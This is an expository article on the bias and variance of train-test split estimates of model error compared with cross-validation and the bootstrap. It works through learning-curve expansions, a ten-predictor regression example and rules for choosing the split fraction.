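# The bias of train-test splitting as an estimate of a learned model's performance, compared with cross-validation and the bootstrap

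## What a performance estimate is supposed to estimate

A predictive model is a rule that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. Performance estimation predicts how wrong the model will be on new cases, usually from only the data used to build it. Many practitioners use a train-test split, in which they fit a model to part of the data and score it on the rest. Others use cross-validation, which rotates the tested part, or the bootstrap, which trains on random resamples of the data. Still others score the model on its own training data and correct the result. Much of the disagreement between supporters of these methods is about what quantity the methods estimate.

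Suppose a hospital has records of 100 past patients, each listing age, weight, disease history and whether the patient survived a certain operation. Efron (1983) used a similar example in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*. The hospital wants a model that predicts survival, and it will get no more labelled records before the model goes into use. An analyst trains a model on 80 records and tests it on the other 20. It makes four mistakes, so the analyst records an error rate of 20%. The analyst then retrains on all 100 records, because more data usually makes a better model, and the hospital deploys the result.

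The 20% is the score of a model the hospital has discarded, and nobody has tested the refitted model it deployed. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning* that a refitted model has no independent assessment unless there is another untouched test set, which the hospital doesn't have.

### Loss, population risk and apparent error

A loss function assigns a number to each prediction, larger for worse predictions. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual choice is zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. For numerical outcomes, people mostly use the squared or absolute difference between prediction and truth.

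The population risk of a fixed model is its average loss on new cases from the distribution that produced the data. An infinitely large test set would give its exact value, but an analyst with 100 records can only estimate it. The easiest way is to score the model on the records used to train it. This score is the apparent error, also called the training error or, in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026), the resubstitution risk.

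Apparent error is usually too low because the model was fitted to the same cases used to compute the error. Efron called this shortfall, population risk minus apparent error, the optimism. (Some textbooks replace population risk with the error on fresh outcomes at the same predictor values, which typically gives a smaller quantity.) The optimism can be large: in Efron's simulations with 14 cases and five predictors, a linear discriminant (a classical rule that separates two classes by a flat boundary) misclassified 7.2% of its training cases on average and 25.0% of new ones. With 20 cases the figures were 9.9% and 21.9%.

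*Improvements on Cross-Validation* (Efron and Tibshirani, 1997) gives a more extreme example. Suppose the labels are coin flips that have nothing to do with the predictors. A nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the closest training case, and the closest case to any training case is itself, so the rule's apparent error is zero. Its population risk is 50%, as for any other rule on that problem.

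The holdout estimate avoids this by scoring a model only on cases kept out of its training. In the hospital example, the estimate is the 20% average loss of the split model (the one trained on 80 records) on the remaining 20 records.

### Three targets for one number

A learning procedure is everything that happens between the raw data and the finished model, including any scaling, tuning or choice of variables. Its learning curve R(n) is the expected population risk of the model it produces from n training cases, averaged over the training sets of size n that could be drawn from the distribution. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, distinguish this expected curve from the individual curve for one particular sequence of training sets, which can be erratic because one sample of 80 patients may happen to produce a better model than another. The expected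 curve normally falls as n grows, though the survey describes learners for which it rises over some range.

The hospital's 20% could stand for three different things:

- **The risk of the full-sample model.** This is the population risk of the one model trained on these particular 100 records. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, take it to be what a practitioner deploying a specific model most wants to know. It is a random quantity, since another 100 patients would have given a different model with a different risk.
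- **The expected risk of the procedure, R(100).** This averages the risk of the full-sample model over all the sets of 100 patients that might have turned up. It matters to a researcher who is comparing algorithms and has no stake in any single fitted model.
- **The risk of the split model.** This is the population risk of the model trained on the 80 records, which nobody intends to use.

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, complain that researchers often conflate the fitted model with the algorithm. For example, researchers report that logistic regression performs well on some problem, but support this with a holdout score for one fitted logistic regression. Statisticians disagree about which of the two deserves attention, but the arithmetic of the holdout estimate is the same either way.

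The 20 test patients are fresh draws from the distribution and played no part in training the split model. If we treat that model as fixed, its expected loss on each patient is its population risk, and so is its expected average loss over all 20. The holdout estimate is therefore exactly unbiased for the split model's risk. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, call this the key property of the train-test split. It requires no assumptions about the learner and no large sample.

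The same estimate is generally biased for the risk of the deployed model. Averaged over all possible datasets, the holdout estimate equals R(80), while the risk of the full-sample model averages R(100). The bias is

R(80) − R(100),

and it is the same whether the target is the full-sample model or the procedure. It vanishes only when the learning curve has the same height at 80 and at 100. On a falling curve it is positive, so the test score makes the deployed model look somewhat worse than it is. In a simulated linear regression with ten predictors, *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) gives an average absolute error of 0.859 for estimates from models trained on 80 cases and 0.851 for the models trained on all 90.

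### Bias, variance and mean squared error

The bias of an estimate is its average over repeated datasets and repeated random splits, minus the target. When the estimate is an error rate, a positive bias is pessimistic; when it is an accuracy, a positive bias is flattering. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimate from its own average, and the standard deviation is the square root of that. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between estimate and target. For a fixed target such as R(100),

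mean squared error = bias² + variance.

The bias and variance of a performance estimate are different from the bias and variance of the learner, and Baygin and colleagues warn against confusing them. The precision of a score depends partly on the size of the test set, so even a very stable learner can get an erratic score from 20 patients, while a huge test set can give a precise score for a very unstable one.

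Twenty patients is a small test set. If the split model's population risk is 20%, then chance in who lands among the test cases gives the holdout estimate a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 20), or about 8.9 percentage points. Suppose that the bias is one percentage point. The root of the mean squared error is then √(1 + 80), which is 9.0 points, and removing the bias altogether would bring it down to 8.9. (Variation between one split model and another adds to the variance, and this sum leaves it out.)

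When the target is the risk of the full-sample model, the target varies from dataset to dataset, as the estimate does. For linear regression with many predictors, Bates and colleagues show that the estimate's mean squared error is then approximately the sum of its squared bias, its variance, and the variance of the full-sample model's risk around R(n).

### What "order 1/n" means

The order of an error describes how fast it shrinks as the sample size n grows. Once n is reasonably large, an error of order 1/n behaves like a constant divided by n, and an error of order 1/√n behaves like a constant divided by √n. The values below use a constant of 1.

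| Order | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | Shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1/n | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 1/n² | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 10,000 |

A first-order bias is a systematic error that shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of cases, and a second-order bias shrinks like 1/n². The random error in a holdout estimate usually shrinks like 1/√n, because the estimate averages over a fixed share of the cases. In the hospital example, going from 100 records to 10,000 with the same 80/20 split cuts the standard deviation from 8.9 points to 0.89. A first-order bias of one point would fall to 0.01 points, so the standard deviation would go from about nine times the bias to about ninety times.

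The constant multiplying 1/n can matter as much as the order. The lecture notes *Prediction Goals and Prediction Errors* derive an average squared error of σ² + σ²p/n for least squares when the true relationship is linear and the model predicts new outcomes at the training inputs. Here σ² is the noise variance and p is the number of regressors. The excess over the noise is of order 1/n, but the constant is σ²p. With ten regressors and σ² = 1, the excess is 0.1 at n = 100, ten times the figure in the table.

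Bates and colleagues find that the bias of cross-validation is typically of order 1/n, where n is the number of cases, when the model has a fixed number of parameters. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to n and the number of folds stays fixed, the bias can approach a nonzero constant.

### How the methods divide the data

To make a split, the analyst randomly shuffles the records and divides them once, say into 80 for training and 20 for testing. Shuffling the same data differently gives a different score. The proportions are largely a matter of preference; the lecture notes *Estimating Error and Selecting Models* list 50/50, 60/40 and 75/25 as common.

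In K-fold cross-validation, the analyst splits the shuffled records into K equal parts, trains K models, each on all the parts but one, scores each model on the part left out of its training, and averages the losses. With K = 10, the hospital trains ten models on 90 records each. With K = 100 (leave-one-out cross-validation), it trains a hundred models on 99 records each.

A bootstrap sample consists of n draws with replacement from the n patients in the data. Some patients appear twice or more and others not at all, so a bootstrap sample of 100 contains about 63 distinct patients on average. The analyst trains a model on each of many such samples and can test each model on the roughly 37 patients not in its sample.

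With all of these methods, the analyst tests stand-ins for the deployed model. Leave-one-out cross-validation comes closest to the deployed model's training size, but its average is still R(99).

### Independent cases from one distribution

The definitions above assume that the 100 patients and the future patients are all independent draws from a single distribution. Efron assumes nothing else about that distribution, which can have any shape and is unknown to the analyst. But independence fails easily in practice.

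Baygin and colleagues consider 600 short segments of brain-wave recording, 20 from each of 30 people. If segments from the same person have a correlation of 0.6, the usual approximation for the effective sample size is 600 / (1 + 19 × 0.6), or about 48. Splitting the 600 segments at random adds another problem because it puts the same people in both the training and test sets, so the model can score well by learning features peculiar to each person. An estimate of performance on new people requires keeping all of each person's segments in the same set.

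Preparing the data can also make the model depend on the test cases. Moscovich and Rosset found that even steps that don't use the labels, such as keeping only the predictors that vary most across the whole dataset, can bias the estimate substantially in either direction, though many practitioners consider them safe to do before splitting. Of 20 papers published in *Science* over a year and a half that used cross-validated prediction, seven had first processed the full dataset in some such way. The analyst avoids the problem by learning every such step from the training part alone and then applying it unchanged to the test part.

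Even if the 100 records are perfectly independent, they may not represent future patients. Suppose that a year after deployment the hospital begins to accept much sicker patients. The model's average loss on them may be far from its population risk under the old distribution. A split, cross-validation and the bootstrap cannot detect this, because they all take their test cases from the original records. If the data cover several hospitals, holding out whole hospitals does test whether a model carries over to a new site, but only for differences already present in the data. To detect a later change, the hospital needs data from after the change.

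## Why a split is biased at order 1/n

The bias of the hospital's 80/20 split is R(80) − R(100), so it depends on how much the learning curve falls between 80 and 100 cases. For smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, such as linear regression, we can use calculus to show that the expected risk exceeds its limit R(∞) by about a/n once n is reasonably large. The constant a depends on the model and the distribution but not on n. The bias of a split is therefore approximately the difference between two such terms, one for the training size and one for the full sample size.

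### A model with one parameter

Consider a model that ignores the predictors and always predicts the average outcome of its training cases. Suppose that outcomes have mean μ and variance σ², and that the loss is squared error. No constant prediction beats μ, whose risk is σ². The analyst doesn't know μ and uses the training average instead, which misses μ by a random amount with variance σ²/n. A new outcome is independent of that miss, so the two variances add:

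R(n) = σ² + σ²/n.

This is exact for every n, with R(∞) = σ² and a = σ².

The average looks more accurate on its training cases than it is on new ones, because it is the constant that fits the training cases best. Its expected apparent error, the mean squared distance between the n outcomes and their own average, is σ² − σ²/n, which is why the usual variance estimate divides by n − 1. This is as far below σ² as the population risk is above it.

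### The general expansion

Let the model have d adjustable parameters, collected in a vector θ. Training chooses the values θ̂ that minimise the average loss on the training cases. The values θ* minimise the population risk. R(∞) is the population risk at θ*, which is the lowest risk the model can achieve, even if it describes the world poorly.

Near θ*, the population risk is shaped like the bottom of a bowl. The slope is zero at the lowest point, so an expansion around θ* has no linear term, and the extra risk from using θ̂ is approximately quadratic:

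risk of θ̂ ≈ R(∞) + ½(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Q (θ̂ − θ*).

Here Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the population risk at θ*. It measures how sharply the risk curves there, and when the curvature is high, a small error in θ̂ adds a lot of risk.

At θ*, the gradient of the loss (its slope in each parameter) averages zero over the population. Over a sample of n cases, the average differs slightly from zero, with covariance G/n, where G is the covariance of the gradient for a single case. The training loss is therefore lowest at a point θ̂ a little away from θ*, at a distance of roughly the sample's average gradient divided by the curvature Q. The covariance matrix of θ̂ is then about Q⁻¹GQ⁻¹/n, as Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari set out in *Network Information Criterion* (1994).

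Averaging the quadratic term over training sets then gives

R(n) ≈ R(∞) + a/n, with a = ½ tr(GQ⁻¹),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. In words, a is half the curvature of the risk multiplied by n times the variance of the parameters. For the training average, the curvature is 2 and n times the variance is σ², which gives a = σ² again.

Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari derive this result in *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks* for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after each randomly drawn training case. With a fixed step size the parameters keep fluctuating. This adds another term to the risk, and more data does not remove it. The same term appears in the apparent error, so it cancels out of the optimism. To first order it is also the same at every training size, so it cancels out of the bias of a split.

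The constant a is simple in two common cases. With squared error, a correct model and noise of constant variance σ², it is σ²d. With log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome), it is d/2 for a correct model fitted by maximum likelihood. Amari and Murata (1993), in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, call the log-loss result a universal law because it holds for any regular model, whatever its structure. In both cases a is proportional to the number of parameters. If the model is wrong, G and Q no longer match in this way, and a can be larger or smaller than the parameter count suggests.

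The 1/n expansion describes one learner on one distribution, where the learning curve usually falls faster than the 1/√n rate familiar from statistical learning theory. *An imputation method for estimating the learning curve in classification problems* (2012) explains that the classical bounds of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which fall like 1/√n in the most realistic settings, are worst-case bounds that must hold for any distribution of the predictors.

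### From the learning curve to the bias

If the analyst trains on a fraction p of the n cases, the bias of the holdout estimate is

R(pn) − R(n) ≈ a/(pn) − a/n = a(1 − p)/(pn).

Burman (1989), in *A comparative study of ordinary cross-validation*, derived the same formula in a different way. He wrote the bias as a/n, where a is a constant, multiplied by the ratio of test-set size to training-set size. For an 80/20 split this ratio is 1/4, so the bias is a/(4n). For a 50/50 split it is 1, so the bias is four times as large. K-fold cross-validation has the same bias as a single split with the same training fraction, so its ratio is 1/(K − 1). In leave-one-out cross-validation K equals n, so the bias is a/(n(n − 1)), which is of order 1/n².

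The number of splits does not appear in the formula. Burman checked this by simulating 40,000 small datasets in which the true relationship was quadratic and the model was a straight line. With 12 cases and 50/50 splits, going from two random splits to four cut the standard deviation of the estimate's error from 2.59 to 2.19, but the bias was 0.74 with two splits and 0.75 with four. The average risk of the full-sample model was 2.57. With 24 cases, the bias fell by about two thirds, to about 0.25. The first-order formula predicts that doubling n halves the bias, but the higher-order terms in the expansion are still substantial at n = 12.

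### The apparent error is too low by a/n

The same quadratic term gives the average apparent error. This time, expand the training loss around θ̂, where its own slope is zero. Moving from θ̂ to θ* raises the training loss by about ½(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀQ(θ̂ − θ*), which averages a/n. The training loss at θ* averages exactly R(∞), because θ* is a fixed set of values that owes nothing to the sample. So the apparent error averages about

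R(∞) − a/n,

and the optimism averages about 2a/n. Half of this comes from real harm, since θ̂ predicts new cases worse than θ* does. The other half comes from θ̂ fitting the chance features of the training cases, which makes it score better on them than θ* would.

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2024) observe in *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* that for parametric models the apparent error and K-fold cross-validation both have biases of order 1/n, in opposite directions. The order alone therefore favours neither method, but the constants differ. An 80/20 split is too pessimistic by a/(4n), while the apparent error is too optimistic by 2a/n, which is eight times as much. By the first-order formula, a split has the larger bias only if it trains on less than a third of the data.

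An estimate of the coefficient *a* can also be used to correct the apparent error, by adding 2*a*/n. With log loss and a correct model, the correction is d/n, which is, up to a scale factor, the penalty in Akaike's information criterion, a standard score for choosing between models. The network information criterion of Murata and colleagues uses tr(GQ⁻¹)/n instead, which does not require the model to be correct. They warn that the symmetry holds only on average. In any one dataset, the apparent error also contains a random term of order 1/√n, which is much larger than the correction. When one model is a special case of another, this term is almost the same for both and cancels when they are compared, but it does not cancel for two unrelated models.

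### Ten predictors and 100 cases

For least squares, the approximation can be compared with exact values. Suppose the outcome is a linear function of ten predictors plus noise with variance 1, the predictors are jointly normal, and the analyst fits ten slopes and no intercept to 100 cases. Then d = 10 and a = 10.

The error on a new case has two independent parts, the noise in its outcome and the effect of the errors in the fitted slopes. Given the training predictors, the slope errors have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the table of training predictors with one row per case. For normal predictors with covariance Σ, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1), the mean of what statisticians call an inverse Wishart distribution. A new case has predictors with the same covariance Σ, so Σ cancels, leaving

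R(n) = σ²(1 + d/(n − d − 1)).

Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) give this argument in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*. Because Σ cancels, correlation between the predictors does not change the risk, however much it affects the individual slope estimates.

The ten fitted slopes absorb the noise in ten of the hundred dimensions in which it can vary, so the apparent error, the average squared residual, is σ²(1 − d/n), or 0.900. This equals R(∞) − a/n exactly. Subtracting it from the risk gives the optimism, σ²(d/n + d/(n − d − 1)), which is 0.212 here. The first-order approximation, 2a/n, gives 0.200. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) uses the exact formula for optimism as the reference for measuring the complexity of other models.

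| Training cases | Exact risk | First-order risk | Exact bias | First-order bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.256 | 1.200 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
| 80 | 1.145 | 1.125 | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| 90 | 1.127 | 1.111 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| 99 | 1.114 | 1.101 | 0.0013 | 0.0010 |
| 100 (full sample) | 1.112 | 1.100 | 0 | 0 |

The first-order formula reproduces the pattern in the table but understates every bias by between a fifth and a third. It omits the next term in the expansion of the risk, d(d + 1)/n², which is positive and grows quickly as the training set shrinks. The approximation is much better with 1,000 cases, where the exact bias of an 80/20 split is 0.00256 and the formula gives 0.00250.

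The bias of 0.033 is small compared with the noise in the test score. If the noise in the outcomes is normal, a split model with a risk of 1.145 makes normally distributed errors with that variance, and its squared error on one new case has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.145, or 1.62. Averaging over 20 test cases reduces this to 0.36, which is still eleven times the bias. As in the hospital example, removing the bias would barely help an analyst with one dataset and one split, since the root mean squared error would fall only from 0.3635 to 0.3620.

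A 50/50 split even does better than an 80/20 split at estimating R(100) in this example. Its bias is more than four times as large, but 50 test cases bring the standard deviation down to 0.25, and the root of the mean squared error is 0.29. (These sums leave out the variation between one split model and another, which is too small here to change the ranking.)

The best split depends on the analyst's goal. *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2025) proposes choosing the test size that minimises the split model's loss, net of noise, plus the variance of the estimate of that loss. This criterion penalises poor training directly, so it favours smaller test sets. In the ten-predictor example, it is lowest with about 15 test cases. The best test size depends on the noise variance, which analysts rarely know. McAlinn and Takanashi argue that anyone who picks 80/20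 by habit has implicitly assumed a value for it.

### How so small a bias can matter

Averaging scores over independent datasets reduces noise but does not reduce bias. If a researcher runs the same 80/20 evaluation on 25 independent datasets like this one, the standard deviation of the average score is 0.07. With about 124 datasets it is 0.033, the same as the bias. Beyond that, the bias is the larger error, and adding datasets only makes the estimate of R(80) more precise.

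Repeating the split on a single dataset helps less, since all the splits share the same 100 cases. Burman's leading-order formula for linear regression gives a standard deviation of about 0.32 for one 80/20 split, falling towards 0.14 as the number of splits grows. (The formula takes the risk to be 1 instead of 1.145, so its value for one split is a little below 0.36.) With many splits, the bias of 0.033 makes up a larger but still modest share of the total error.

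Comparisons between learners can be more distorted, because a split penalizes a learner more when its learning curve is still steep. Suppose we compare the ten-predictor regression with one that uses only two of those predictors. Assume the predictors are independent and the eight omitted ones together contribute 0.10 to the variance of the outcome. In the smaller model, their contribution acts as extra noise, so the model's risk is 1.10 × (1 + 2/(n − 3)).

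| Model | Risk when trained on 80 | Risk when trained on 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten predictors | 1.145 | 1.112 |
| Two predictors | 1.129 | 1.123 |

The larger model is better to deploy, but the smaller one scores better on average under an 80/20 split, because the split adds 0.033 to the larger model's score and only 0.006 to the smaller model's. Testing both models on the same cases cancels much of the noise but not this difference in bias, and averaging over more datasets makes the wrong choice more certain. If the curves didn't cross between 80 and 100 cases, the split would still bias the estimated gap between the models but would rank them correctly on average.

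Crossing curves also make it harder to pick the best learner on real data. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured the learning curves of about two dozen standard learners on up to 265 classification datasets. It then tested successive halving, which compares learners on small training sets, drops the worst and continues with more data. The method almost always found the best or second-best of five learners whose curves rarely cross, but did so less often for five whose curves often cross. This is a more severe test than an ordinary split, because successive halving starts with much less than 80% of the data.

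### Where the expansion fails

The derivation assumed that training and testing use the same loss. The hospital's analyst might instead fit a logistic regression by log loss and then report its error rate. θ* minimises the log loss, so the error rate may have a nonzero slope there, in which case the linear term in the expansion remains. If the population error rate varies smoothly with θ, this term is usually also of order 1/n, because the average of θ̂ differs from θ* by an amount of that order. But the constant is no longer ½ tr(GQ⁻¹) and can have either sign, and the apparent error and the risk need not differ from the error rate at θ* by equal and opposite amounts.

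The 1/n scaling can still be fairly accurate. In Efron's simulations with five predictors, the optimism at 20 cases was 0.67 times the optimism at 14, close to the 0.70 (14/20) that the scaling implies.

Some learners have no smooth loss surface to expand around a minimum. A decision tree changes abruptly when a new case alters which variable it splits on, and a nearest-neighbour rule has no fixed list of parameters. Burman's proof is similarly limited because it requires the loss to respond smoothly to small changes in the distribution of the training data. Nearest-neighbour rules and forests often improve more slowly than 1/n, which makes the bias of a train-test split larger.

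The expansion is also accurate only when there are many more cases than parameters. With 50 predictors instead of ten, and still 100 cases, the exact risk is 2.02 for the full-sample model and 2.72 after training on 80 cases. The bias is therefore 0.70, but the first-order formula gives 0.125. A 50/50 split leaves 50 cases to fit 50 slopes, and the expected risk is infinite. If the model has one predictor for every ten cases, the bias of an 80/20 split stays near 0.032 however large n becomes.

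Even the exact formula is accurate only for some distributions of the predictors. Rosset and Tibshirani simulated 100 cases with 50 correlated predictors, and the formula worked very well when the predictors were normal or uniform. When they were heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common, the part of the risk that comes from new predictor values was well above what the formula implies.

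A neural network may have more parameters than the data can determine, even with many cases. If two hidden units have identical incoming weights, the network behaves like a smaller one, and some changes to its parameters leave its predictions unchanged. The loss is then flat in those directions, so Q has no inverse and a is undefined. Murata and colleagues responded to this objection in *Network Information Criterion*. They expected a limiting value of a to work in such cases, but did not prove it.

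A learning curve can also rise, in which case a split underestimates the deployed model's risk. One example is peaking, where the risk climbs to a maximum as n approaches the number of predictors and then falls. Loog and Viering stress that peaking can occur in the expected curve, not just in unlucky samples, and even when the model is correct.

For example, suppose there are d = 110 independent predictors with variance 1, noise with variance 1, and true slopes whose squares sum to 1. With n < 110 training cases, infinitely many sets of slopes fit the data perfectly, and a common choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares. For n below d − 1, its expected risk is 1 + n/(d − n − 1) + (1 − n/d), which is 4.0 with 80 training cases and 12.2 with 100. The average loss from an 80/20 split of 100 cases would therefore be 4.0, about a third of the average risk of the deployed model, which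 is trained on all 100.

Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reviewed the literature and concluded that no single formula fits all learning curves. On 72 curated datasets, Yan and colleagues found that 11% of curves rose significantly somewhere, and that 14% either rose or broke the rule of diminishing returns. Their test could produce up to 5% false alarms. A few learners accounted for most of the flagged curves. The test flagged 38% of the curves for linear discriminant analysis and 58% for one type of support vector machine, but only 1.5% for decision trees and 5.3% for logistic regression. Rescaling the predictors rarely helped. A curve that rises somewhere may still be falling between 80% and 100% of the data, so the share of splits that overestimate the deployed model's performance is probably smaller than these figures.

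## The case for one untouched test set

A test score is a sound measurement of the split model even where the 1/n expansion fails. An analyst can interpret it without knowing how the learner works, how fast it improves with data, or whether changing one training case would produce a very different model.

The teaching page *Learning Bounds and the Test Set* (2025) gives an extreme example, fitting polynomials to 24 of 30 data points and testing them on the other six. A cubic has a mean squared error of 0.0050 on the training points and 0.0059 on the test points, while a polynomial of degree 19 has errors of 0.0028 and 278. Six points can't give a precise estimate, but they are enough to show, without any theory of polynomials, that the second model is useless.

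### Intervals for the split model's accuracy

If the split model's accuracy is q, the number of correct predictions on m independent test cases has a binomial distribution with m trials and success probability q. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, uses the normal approximation to get a 95% interval:

observed accuracy ± 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / m).

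For an accuracy of 0.90, the margin is 5.9 percentage points with 100 test cases and 0.59 points with 10,000.

The approximation is poor when the test set is small or the accuracy is close to 1. For a model that gets ten out of ten right, the formula gives a margin of zero. The exact binomial interval, which contains every value of q reasonably compatible with the observed count, runs from 69% to 100% in this case, as Dobbin and Simon (2011) note in *Optimally splitting cases for training and testing high dimensional classifiers*.

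Hoeffding's inequality is more general and applies to any loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 95%, the average test loss is within √(ln 40 / (2m)), or about 1.36/√m, of the population risk, whatever the distribution of the data.

| 95% interval | 90 correct out of 100 | 9,000 correct out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 84.1% to 95.9% | 89.4% to 90.6% |
| Exact binomial | 82.4% to 95.1% | 89.4% to 90.6% |
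| Hoeffding | 76.4% to 100% | 88.6% to 91.4% |

Hoeffding's interval is more than twice as wide as the others at 10,000 cases because it must hold for every bounded loss. The interval does not apply to squared error, which has no upper limit. In the polynomial example, a single test point could account for nearly all of the 278.

All three intervals are for the model trained on the training set alone. If the analyst refits on all the data, the lower end of the interval is usually a conservative estimate of the new model's performance, since more data improves most models, but the 95% guarantee does not apply to the new model. The guarantee also fails if anyone has used the test scores to choose the model.

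A single test set is easy to protect from such use. Dobbin and Simon note that in a large collaboration a neutral party can keep the test set under "lock and key" while several groups build models. In cross-validation, a neutral party can't withhold the data from the model builders, because they need every case for training at some point. Dobbin and Simon add that many journals and reviewers distrust cross-validation, because researchers have so often misused it, and ask for validation on a separate sample. A single split also takes the least computation, since it needs one training run and K-fold cross-validation needs K.

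### Deploying the split model

The analyst can also skip the refit and deploy the split model. The test score then has no bias to correct, and the interval applies to the model in use. But users get slightly worse predictions, because the model's expected risk is R(80) instead of R(100). In the ten-predictor regression of the previous section, this raises the expected risk from 1.112 to 1.145, which makes the part above the noise 29% larger.

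With a million cases, the loss from holding out a test set is negligible. The analyst can hold out 10,000 cases, or 1%, and measure an accuracy of 0.90 to within 0.6 percentage points. Training the ten-predictor regression on 1% less data raises its risk by about 0.0000001, according to the first-order formula.

Some learners improve much more slowly than 1/n, but they too lose little when data is held out. Suppose a learner's excess risk above its limit shrinks only like n to the power −0.1. Holding out 1% of the data then raises this excess by 0.1%, and holding out 20% raises it by 2.3%. The loss is trivial when a test set can contain many cases and still be a tiny share of the data, which is impossible with 100 cases. Baygin and colleagues make a similar point about 80/20 splits, which they consider entirely adequate for 100,000 independent cases and unusable for 50 patients of whom five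 are positive. On average, such a split leaves one positive patient in the test set.

### Where the noise in a single split comes from

A different random split changes the score for two reasons. It changes the test cases, and it changes the training cases and so the model. Dobbin and Simon separate the two and add the bias, taking the accuracy of the classifier trained on the full dataset as the target:

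mean squared error = variance from the training cases + variance from the test cases + bias².

For zero-one loss, the variance from the test cases is the binomial variance used to compute the intervals above. The variance from the training cases is the variance of the split model's risk across training sets.

For least squares, Joseph (2022), in *Optimal Ratio for Data Splitting*, derives an approximate formula for the variance of the test score. With t training cases, m test cases and d parameters, it is

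σ⁴ (2/m + 4d/(mt) + 2d/t²).

The first two terms vanish as the test set grows, so they come from the choice of test cases. The last depends only on the training set. For the ten-predictor regression with an 80/20 split, the test cases contribute 0.125 and the training cases 0.003.

When the predictors and noise are normal, the exact values can also be calculated, because the split model's excess risk is σ² times a ratio of two independent chi-squared variables. The table gives these values for σ² = 1 and 100 cases, with R(100) as the target. They include the variation between split models, which the sums in the previous section left out.

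| Training / test | Bias | Standard deviation from test cases | Standard deviation from training cases | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.144 | 0.253 | 0.132 | 0.319 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.092 | 0.270 | 0.102 | 0.303 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.033 | 0.363 | 0.070 | 0.371 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.014 | 0.505 | 0.061 | 0.508 |

Moving ten cases from the test set to the training set, from 80/20 to 90/10, lowers the bias by only 0.018 but raises the standard deviation from the test cases by 0.142. The total error is lowest with 40 test cases, twice as many as in the usual 80/20 split. Dobbin and Simon found a similar pattern in simulated gene-expression data. The variance from the training cases was usually small, the bias dominated when the training set was small, and the variance from the test cases dominated when the test set was very small.

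Baygin and colleagues constructed a teaching example to show how much changing the split can move a score. Their dataset has 120 cases, 20 of them positive, and a random 15% test set contains 18. The model gets 17 of the 18 right under one split (94.4% accuracy) and 14 under another (77.8%). A difference of this size is ordinary for 18 cases. The exact 95% intervals are 73% to 99.9% and 52% to 94%, respectively, so the two results are largely compatible.

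Accuracy also hides a problem with the rare class in this example. The test set should contain three positive cases, but about 15% of random splits leave it with one or none. If it has one, a rule that always predicts "negative" is right in 17 of 18 cases. Stratified splitting, which samples positives and negatives separately, fixes the number at three. Even then, each missed positive lowers the share of positives detected by 33 percentage points.

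### Choosing the split fraction

*PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who don't program, gives 80:20 as the conventional split, or 64:16:20 with a validation set for tuning, and notes that there is no consensus on either. Joseph traces the justification for 80:20 to the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that 20% of causes produce 80% of effects. The principle has no bearing on how well a test score estimates risk. Published rules differ so much largely because their proponents minimise different quantities.

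Rules that aim only at a precise score favour large test sets. *Optimality of Training/Test Size and Resampling Effectiveness of Cross-Validation Estimators* (2015) finds that, for a range of common losses, an even split minimises the variance, and training on the usual 70% to 80% raises it substantially. This fits the ten-predictor example, where the variance is lowest with 47 test cases. For linear regression with very many cases, *Test Set Sizing Via Random Matrix Theory* (2021) favours an even larger share for testing, with the training set growing only as the 2/3 power of the number of cases. A hundred times as much data would then mean only about 22 times as many training cases. This is because the variance from the training cases falls like 1/t², while the variance from the test cases falls only like 1/m. Such a split makes sense only if the analyst refits the model afterwards, because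 the model fitted to the training set alone is needlessly poor.

Dobbin and Simon choose the split that minimises the mean squared error around the accuracy of the full-sample model, which includes bias as well as variance. In their simulations, the best share of cases to train on was mostly between 40% and 80%. Training on two thirds was close to the best choice when there were at least 100 cases and accuracy was 85% or more. When the classes were almost impossible to tell apart, the best training set had only ten cases, because training on more could not help.

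In five real gene-expression datasets, their estimate of the best training share ranged from 26% to 63%. Training on two thirds of the cases instead added at most 0.022 to the root mean squared error. With 50 cases, the best split was typically 40 for training and 10 for testing. However, they consider 50 cases too few to split and recommend resampling instead.

They also offer an algorithm that finds the best split of a particular dataset by retraining on 1,000 random splits at each of many training sizes. An analyst who uses it loses the advantage of training only once, and the test labels influence the study's design before the final split is made.

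Joseph adds a penalty for poor training by minimising the average squared test score, which equals the squared mean of the score plus its variance. If γ is the share of cases in the test set and n is large, this amounts to minimising

2d/(1 − γ) + 2/γ.

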